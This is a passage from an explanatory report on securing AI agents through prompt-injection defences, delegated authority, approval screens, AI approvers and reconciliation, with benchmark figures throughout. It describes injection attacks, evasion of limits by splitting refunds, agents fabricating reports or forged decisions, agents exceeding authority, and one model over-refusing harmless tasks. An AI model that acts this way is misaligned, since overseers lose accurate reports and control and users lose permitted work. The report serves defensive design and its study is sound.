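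The rule blocks legitimate work that needs all three properties. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code to a public repository, which would require an exception from the owner or a trusted process for cleaning the data and handing it to a new session. They report no benchmark result for the rule, so it is unclear from their paper how many tasks it would block. The shop's agent would break the rule every day, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The rule also doesn't stop harm that needs only two of the properties. An agent with no access to private data could still believe a false story and issue a refund.

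### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent work with untrusted text but keeps that text away from the model that plans its actions. This planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads outside text but has no tools. If a user asks the agent to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague, the planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them and sends the result. An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add another email to the program, because the planner never reads the notes.

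Hidden text could still corrupt a value that the program uses, such as an email address copied from the notes. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). At each tool call, software checks these labels against the owner's policies and can stop private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separating planning from reading, with data policies switched off. They adapted AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks for testing prompt injection, so that a central agent delegated work to specialised ones. They ran five models on the harmless tasks and on 949 versions containing attacks.

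| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

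On average, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks all passed from one agent to another. But with CaMeL, GPT-4.1 could no longer complete about half of the tasks it had been able to complete, and GPT-5.5 could no longer complete about 15%. Most failures arose because the planner commits to a program before seeing any data. If an agent using CaMeL finds something unexpected, it can't add a step as an ordinary agent could, and can only follow paths that the planner anticipated.

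Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL reduced the model's completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The models that lost the least with CaMeL were also the least vulnerable without it on this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it reduced the number of tasks completed with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, people could adapt their attacks, and they succeeded against every model tested.

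Data policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, in a rerun on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the share of tasks completed, to 37.5%. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded. The paper's own system, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Developers comparing their own system with a rival have an interest in the result, but it suggests that an agent's data can be tracked strictly without halving the number of tasks it completes.

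CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, which a shop can't assume about its customers. The shop would have to write the request itself and treat the customer's message as outside text. The resulting program might look up the order, have the second model judge whether the claim is convincing, and then pay the refund or call staff. No customer could make this program refund a different order or email out the customer list, but one who lied convincingly would still get a refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", and CaMeL permits it because the planner wrote both outcomes into the program.

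### Programmable rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules, without changing the agent's design. A rule can refer to a tool's name and inputs, for example to allow Slack messages to only one named person. The software blocks any call that no rule permits and tells the agent why, so that it can try something else.

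Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Because that model could also be fooled, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether each revision would allow any call that the old rules did not. A revision that only narrows the rules takes effect at once, and any other needs approval.

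In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs approval to read emails and post messages. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools the model that writes the rules, the agent would need added permission to send email, and whoever approves new permissions can refuse.

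Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The researchers report that agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before. The setup was deliberately pessimistic, because the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. With a person reviewing the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of revisions expanded permissions, so this reviewer would have fairly little to do.

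Progent probably loses fewer tasks than CaMeL because the agent can still change its plan after reading new information, although the two were tested with different models and setups. But the model choosing the actions still reads the attacker's text, and Progent can't prevent it from choosing badly among permitted calls. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into preferring the seller's product over other valid options. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, agents that work by clicking on a screen, or people who approve the wrong expansion of permissions. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

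Like CaMeL, Progent relies on the user's request being honest. If a customer's message shaped the rules for each refund, the customer could influence what the agent may do. The shop can avoid this with what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, a fixed set of rules that Progent applies before any others. If that policy forbids refunds above $100, no rule written for a particular customer can override it.

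### Harm within the permitted range

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a $90 lamp arrived broken. The agent believes her and requests a refund. The request is for her own order, is below $100 and fits within the daily budget, so it passes every check. The hard limit prevents her from getting $400 with the same story, but it doesn't check whether the story is true. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 monthly claims are lies like this one, the shop loses $900 a month even though every payment is within the rules.

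*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a similar case with another design, which uses a programming language's type checks to control where information can go. The system blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark except one. In that attack, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, but the system had followed its policy, which allowed public reviews to reach the user.

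An employee may have permission to do something and still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that companies rely on this restraint and cannot assume agents will show it. Shajari's proposed system reduces an agent's authority when the evidence that justified it no longer applies, and checks each action again just before it takes effect. A $180 refund might pass a check on Sunday, under a temporary limit of $200, then wait in a queue until Monday, when the limit is back to $100. A second check at the moment of payment would reject it. Shajari has tested the system only in simulated trading. It would not help with the lamp, because nothing about the agent or its limit has changed.

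The shop can replace some judgements with hard limits. It could program the refund tool to pay for a lost parcel only when the courier's own system lists it as lost. A customer's story, however persuasive, would not be enough to release the money. The shop can't set the same limit for a lamp that the customer says was broken when they opened the box, because no courier record shows whether it was.

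An agent can also get around a limit by taking several smaller actions that are each permitted. The refund rule in AWS's example checks only the amount in the current request, so an agent under a similar rule with a $100 limit could settle a $270 claim with three refunds of $90. The daily and per-customer budgets described earlier might not catch this, so the payment software also needs to track the total refunded on each order. That total should never exceed what the customer paid, a limit the shop can enforce without estimating how common fraud is. The number of reads needs a limit too, because an agent allowed to read one customer record at a time could otherwise copy the whole database.

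A group of fraudsters can stay below all of these totals by spreading false claims over many accounts and several months. The payment software would then receive the same kinds of orders, amounts and dates as from honest customers, so telling the false claims from the real ones would require evidence about the lamps.

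## Authority passed from one agent to another

To check whether a lamp arrived broken, a shop's refund agent might send the customer's photographs to a second agent that looks for faked damage. The second agent needs permission to open the photographs, and the refund agent has to decide how much to rely on its answer. Agents that share work like this pass both authority and claims to each other.

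### Why an agent needs its own identity

Suppose the shop had given its refund agent the login of a clerk named Maria. The payment service would record every refund as Maria's, including those she never saw. If a $90 refund turned out to be fraudulent, the record would not show whether Maria had approved it, someone had deceived the agent, or another agent had used the same login.

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against sharing logins, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report. NIST is concerned that sharing makes it hard to tell who carried out an operation, which creates legal and privacy problems when the operation is a payment or a transfer of medical data. NIST also objects to long-lived keys because they can end up in log files where outsiders may find them.

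Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a user, never by impersonating one. A delegated credential can record the delegation by naming the principal, the agent, the scope of the permission and its expiry. For example, the refund agent's credential might let it refund up to $100 on one order, on the shop's behalf, for the next ten minutes. The issuer signs the credential, so the payment service can detect any later change to it.

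Much of this can build on OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account on another without learning the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth to agents, according to *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026). A related standard, Token Exchange, can already record that one agent is acting for another, which is acting for Maria. But Muruaga points out that recording a chain does not reduce the authority passed along it. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents cannot change after it is issued, but an agent may attempt actions that nobody listed in advance.

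In February 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten design tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent has an identity that is separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

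### Authority may only shrink

Suppose a manager allows a planning agent to spend $1,000 on a business trip. The planning agent gives a booking agent $400 for a hotel. The booking agent finds a room for $320 and calls a payment agent to pay for it.

| Agent | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Book transport and a hotel for this trip | $1,000 | End of the week |
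| Booking agent | Book the hotel | $400 | End of the day |
| Payment agent | Pay the chosen hotel | $320 | Ten minutes |

No agent in the chain can pass on more authority than it holds. Tomašev and colleagues call this "privilege attenuation". An agent that delegates part of its task must pass on only the permissions that part needs, so that an attacker who takes over the last agent does not gain the authority of the first. If the booking agent followed hidden text on a hotel's website and tried to authorize the payment agent to spend $900, the software would refuse, because the booking agent itself has authority over only $400.

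Software outside the agents works out each new limit. In Muruaga's system, the scope of each agent is

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the agent, pᵢ₋₁ is whoever called it, and S_role is the most that the agent's own role allows. The symbol ⊓ means that the new scope keeps only the resources, actions and types of data found in both of the others, and adds together their lists of forbidden combinations. The payment agent's role might let it pay any of the company's suppliers, but when the booking agent calls it, it can pay only for a hotel.

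An agent may also be competent to use a permission but not to choose who else should have it. The booking agent might be good at choosing hotels but unable to judge an unfamiliar payment agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may grant to others. Under their proposal, an outside verifier would approve a transfer that the agent cannot assess.

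### Why agents must share one budget

Shrinking each agent's limit does not keep total spending below $1,000. The planning agent could give each of three booking agents a $400 limit, which would let them spend $1,200 between them. If each booking agent then passed its full $400 limit to three payment agents, those nine agents could spend $3,600, and every individual limit would still obey the rule.

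The software therefore has to count each payment against every limit above it in the chain. The $320 hotel payment must fit within the payment agent's own limit, what remains of the booking agent's $400 and what remains of the manager's $1,000. If this is the first payment for the trip, it leaves $80 of the booking agent's limit and $680 of the manager's.

Two other agents might then each request $400 at the same moment. If the software checks both requests against the remaining $680 before deducting either, it will approve both, and spending on the trip will reach $1,120. To prevent this, the software must check and deduct each payment in a single step.

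### Six checks on each action

Muruaga, an independent researcher, combines these rules in a system called the Agentic Principal Chain. A gateway outside the model keeps a signed record of the chain, its limits and the actions taken so far. The gateway blocks any action that fails one of six checks.

| Check | What the gateway requires | Example from the business trip |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has a verified place in the chain | An unknown agent cannot pay |
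| Scope | The action fits the agent's scope and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination | The booking agent cannot book a $500 room |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and the current policy | A permission from last month's trip does not work |
| Approval | A high-impact action has a single-use approval for its exact details | Approval to pay $320 does not cover $390 |
| Evidence | The system can record the action before it happens | No payment goes through while the log is offline |
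| Intent | The action fits the task declared at the start | The booking agent cannot delete files |

Muruaga proves two theorems about the system. "Blast radius monotonicity" means that no agent can reach more than the agent that called it. The system gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the harm that misusing it could do, and each agent a ceiling on the total harm score it may use up. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the score fits within

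ceiling − amount already used

Scopes and ceilings cannot grow as one agent calls another, and each agent inherits the amount already used, so the set of reachable resources cannot grow. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each step. Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.14 by changing a calendar entry. It has 0.86 left, enough to reach a customer's personal record (0.72) but not a production database (0.88). The second agent has 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56, enough to reach a shared document (0.40) but not the customer record. A third agent, called by the second, has 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35 and cannot reach the document.

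The theorem depends on consistent scores and on each agent inheriting what earlier agents used. It also covers only a single chain of agents, so it does not prove that several agents working in parallel will stay within a shared budget.

The "composition soundness" theorem concerns harm that requires two types of action, as data theft does. If the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one necessary pair for every such harm, no sequence of permitted actions can cause it. This is because when the agent attempts the second action in a pair, the gateway finds the first in its record and refuses. The gateway must check actions one at a time, and the list must not change during the session. The theorem also assumes that the list is complete, and writing a complete list is the difficult part. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in a test, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to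 39.9%.

### Results on 3,154 test instances

The evaluation covers several kinds of test, most of them from public benchmarks.

| Test | Instances | Result with the six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of two to eight steps | 99 | The system allowed or refused every action as intended |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Successful data theft fell from 100% to 0%, and direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| ASB | 400 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 15% |
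| AgentDojo with a hijacked model | 609 | Successful data theft fell to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| AgentDojo, completion of users' tasks | 949 | Completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval, and by 13.9 without |
| Muruaga's own scenarios | 43 | The system blocked 23 of 24 attacks and allowed the 19 legitimate cases |

For the hijacked-model test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results measure what the gateway alone stops once an attacker has control. The InjecAgent and ASB tests ran no model and only checked whether the rules would block each attack. The two AgentDojo tests draw on the same tasks, so the 3,154 instances are not all independent.

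The system was much better at stopping data theft than at stopping harm from a single permitted action, which accounts for the remaining 60.4% on InjecAgent. It does not check every detail of a permitted action, so a $320 payment to the wrong account might pass. Only one attack got through in Muruaga's own scenarios. It succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway's record of forbidden combinations restarts with each session.

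Muruaga did all of this work alone, designing the system, writing its rules for each benchmark and inventing some of the attacks. Muruaga presents no data from real deployments, and nobody has checked the proofs by machine. The code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Agents that approve what they cannot do

An agent with no access to money can still control where money goes. Suppose the company adds an agent that approves hotel bills, and the payment agent pays whatever it approves. A review of permissions would show that the approval agent cannot make payments, but anyone who deceives it can get a false bill paid.

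In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege misses this kind of influence because it considers each agent's permissions separately. Parisel maps which agents can influence which others. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

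To keep the map manageable, Parisel includes only links that span distant parts of an organisation. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is how many levels below the top of the organisation their branches meet, and F rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, F is 1.75 for the most distant pairs. A link between finance and engineering, which meet one level down, scores about 0.22. Two finance teams meet two levels down and score about 0.05. The company chooses the threshold, which is about 0.22 in the example.

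The method flags an approver that can influence the agent whose access it authorises. It also flags an agent that can influence its own approver. For example, the booking agent might write the explanation that an approval agent reads before releasing more money. Finally, the method flags links that combine powers the company wants to keep separate, such as control of payments and control of production software.

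These flags are prompts for a review, because a possible route between two agents is not evidence that anyone has used it. The threshold can also miss an obvious risk. If the agent that approves bills and the agent that pays them both work entirely within finance, their link falls far below 0.22 and the method ignores it, although separation of duties exists largely to prevent fraud by someone who controls both steps. A lower threshold would catch this link but also flag many harmless ones. Parisel, the paper's only author, illustrates the method with an invented company and does not measure how often its flags are right.

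### False reports between agents

Suppose the payment to the hotel fails, but the payment agent reports that it went through. The booking agent then tells the planning agent that the room is booked, and the planning agent tells the manager. Only the payment agent fabricated anything, while the others relayed what looked like a colleague's report. The manager may think three agents have confirmed the booking, when all three reports depend on one false statement. Agents can pass on a deception in the same way, as Claudius did when it gave its AI manager a forged board decision.

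Longer chains make checking harder because the first agent may have no access to the last one's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it delegated to and send a signed report up the chain. The planning agent would then rely on the booking agent's ability to check the payment agent, and a trusted third party could certify that ability. A signature proves that the booking agent wrote the report, but the hotel may still have no reservation. The planning agent, or software acting for it, should look up the reservation in the hotel's own system.

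### Unjustified requests from a genuine agent

An agent whose identity is genuine can also ask for something it has no right to. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested this with fictional tasks in which one agent had to prepare a briefing document that its user had not approved for publication. Another agent, whose identity was genuine, urged it to release the document anyway. The experiments consisted of 1,260 episodes, all using Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

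In one comparison, the recipient had already agreed to help prepare the briefing. When the sender proposed publication without mentioning that agreement, the recipient made an unauthorised request to publish in 26 of 60 cases. When the sender cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead, the recipient did so in 58 of 60. The user's permissions were the same in both versions, and the recipient exceeded its authority in these cases even though its factual conclusions were correct.

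Claims of authority had no measurable effect, but this is weak evidence that the model could resist them. Without approval, the recipient asked to publish in all 60 cases even when the sender claimed no special role, so the rate could not rise.

In a separate set of attacks, the rate of unauthorised requests rose from 47.5% to 76.3% when recipients could also see the chain of sources behind a report. It fell to 15% when recipients instead received trusted checks of the evidence and instructions to compare each request with the user's permission. Agents completed all 80 legitimate tasks under each arrangement. Boots does not establish which part of the successful defence helped, and larger models might behave differently. A gateway blocked every unauthorised request in the experiments, so none led to publication.

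A valid credential proves who is asking, but not that a claim is true. Suppose the booking agent asks for another $150, saying the hotel has raised its price. The hotel's own system can confirm the new price. The planning agent could then grant the extra money from what remains of the $1,000. If too little remains, only the manager can raise the limit.

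## Approving actions beforehand and verifying them afterwards

A $90 refund for a lamp that never broke can pass every hard limit, because hard limits don't test whether the customer's story is true. The shop can have someone examine the refund before the money is sent, or check it afterwards. Either check depends on good evidence, and an agent that fabricates is a poor source of evidence about its own requests.

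### Which actions wait for a person

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, argue that some decisions may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. For example, they would have the user authorise a large, irreversible financial transaction first. In another example, an assistant asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The paper leaves open whether some actions, such as forming a contract, should always need approval, and how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

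Companies usually require a person to approve actions that are irreversible, costly or affect people or systems outside the organisation. Software practitioners make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access, the use of sensitive data or anything outside the task.

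Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divides actions in a similar way, but often without involving a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that in this mode the agent can read files without any check, and can also edit files inside the current project because programmers can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. An AI classifier examines most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the company's paid individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. One reason it gives for the change is that people were approving almost everything.

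### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. A careful reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these figures alone don't prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

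Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People guarding their own systems may do better, because the testers had none of their own data at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the case for a product that replaces this kind of human judgement.

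Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

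In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Most allowed an unrequested call to the airport, about a third let the agent read bank transactions, and a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because people can welcome help they didn't request.

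Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When asked about excessive actions, they approved 67%. Overall, this group blocked 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited part of the rules group separately, which weakens the comparison. In a third group, an AI reviewer correctly passed all seven excessive actions to participants, who then approved 46% of them.

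Besides fatigue, people are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to rate, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated and 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong.

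A reassuring suggestion may also make experts look less carefully. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also spent less time on those scans. Similarly, a manager who reads "courier confirmed the loss" may see no reason to open the courier's record.

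### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. As Park summarises their argument, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Park adds that an AI system can gain real authority by choosing which options to present and how to describe them, even if a manager still signs off.

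At the shop, 200 refund requests a month are for between $50 and $100, so a manager must approve them. Suppose she checks the evidence for 20 and approves the other 180 based on the agent's one-line summaries. She has formal authority over all 200, but the agent has in effect decided those 180. The agent may also decide which requests she sees. If it turns down an honest customer instead of requesting approval, she has no chance to overrule it. Seymour Cash, the AI manager, had formal authority over Claudius but exercised little control, approving about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied.

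The agent might fabricate the summary, for example by reporting that the courier has confirmed a loss without having contacted the courier. The manager's approval then adds no evidence that the parcel is missing. It may also make the error harder to find, because anyone who reviews the refund later will see that a manager approved it.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, considers evidence most dangerous when it comes from the process that benefits from the conclusion. For example, a coding agent may repair a program and then write the tests that its repair passes. Barings had a similar weakness when one trader ran the office that was supposed to check his trades. Dykstra warns that human oversight becomes "an accountability ritual" without the information needed for real supervision.

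### What an approval request should contain

Even an accurate description of the next step can mislead an approver. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

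The approval screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, with links to the events that support the description. Software outside the agent records those events and tracks which files came from which, so the screen never relies on the agent's account of its work. If the record is incomplete, the software reports a gap instead of treating the action as safe.

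Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
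| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked and with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is unclear whether organising those facts also helped, because the estimated difference between the last two versions ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. Reviewers may also have been more alert than they would be at work, where far fewer than half the requests are unsafe.

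For an $80 refund for a lost parcel, a sound request would include the following:

| Information | Source |
|---|---|
| Exact amount, order and receiving account | The pending request in the payment software |
| What the customer paid, and any earlier refunds | Order and payment records |
| Where the parcel is | The courier's system, which software queries directly |
| The rule on lost parcels | The shop's written policy |
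| Anything nobody could verify | A comparison of the claim with the records above |
| How long the shop can still cancel the payment | The payment service |

The screen can also show the agent's explanation if it clearly separates it from the evidence. The payment software should then accept the approval only for those exact details. If the 200 monthly requests took 33 seconds each instead of 16, the better screen would take the shop's staff about an hour more each month.

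Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If the manager refuses a $90 refund because the evidence is weak, the agent should not then request two refunds of $45. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the person may be tired of answering.

### AI approvers

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, which uses an AI approver, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had faced, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions and a model graded the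 harm.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block too much, examines each action, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. In earlier tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

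The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving a bad action. It removed the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without the results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up, so the design protects less well against fabrication than against persuasion.

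This design would not suit a refund agent, because the shop's customers write the messages that the classifier trusts. The shop should instead show an AI approver the proposed refund alongside the order and courier records.

A checker protects the shop only from mistakes it doesn't share with the agent. If the agent and the checker each miss 10% of bad requests, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 10% do when they miss the same ones, as with the two refund agents described earlier.

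*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much models' mistakes overlap by having them choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the refund example, about 6% of bad requests would pass both the agent and the checker with that correlation. Approving refunds is a different task, so the shop would need to measure the overlap on its own cases.

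Adding more checkers helps less than their number implies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges by this measure. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models that each worked with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and is worth about 3.5.

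A checker from another company may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller ones, but the smaller models were right only 66% of the time, so they would block many honest requests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, did find more overlap between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built specifically to make judgements.

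People may not make up for an AI approver's mistakes either. Anthropic's figures imply that auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and that testers blocked only six of those, so requiring both approvals would still have let 110 through. But the testers saw only the command, and a reviewer with better evidence might have caught more.

Shavit and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction that hijacks an agent may also hijack a monitor that reads the same text. Giving the monitor different evidence is therefore likely to help more than using a different company's model. A program that looks up a parcel number in the courier's database shares none of the language model's blind spots, although the database can contain errors.

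### Logs and reconciliation

Approving every small refund is impractical, so the shop also needs to check what the agent has already done. Shavit and colleagues recommend keeping a log of the agent's actions, which can cover more actions than approval without slowing the work much. Software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent's credentials should not let it edit or delete entries.

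Dykstra notes that a log is evidence that the events it records happened, but not that they were justified. An entry for a $90 refund can show that the agent requested the money and the payment service sent it, but not that the lamp was broken.

Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records kept by different parties. Each night, software could compare the refunds the agent told customers about with the payments on the shop's bank statement. If a refund has no matching payment, the agent may have falsely reported it as complete. A payment the agent never mentioned may be an error or a theft. Software can check every refund instead of a sample, but it must allow for payments that take several days to appear.

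For stock, the shop can compare the agent's orders with suppliers' invoices and the goods that arrive. Someone should also count the stock on the shelves from time to time. If the agent updates the inventory list, checking its claims against that list only compares two of its own reports. The agent Vendo recorded conference supplies as bought when they were not, which a check against the suppliers' order confirmations would have revealed.

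Two records of a payment can be accurate and match even if the shop should never have made the payment. Checking with an outside party can catch some of these cases. For example, staff might ask the courier whether a parcel is really lost, using contact details from the shop's own files because a phone number in a forged letter would lead back to the forger.

The shop also has to consider who gains from the answer. Asking customers can reveal missing payments, since a customer who never received a promised refund is likely to complain, but a customer who received $90 for an undamaged lamp has a strong reason to say the refund was correct.

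### Random audits

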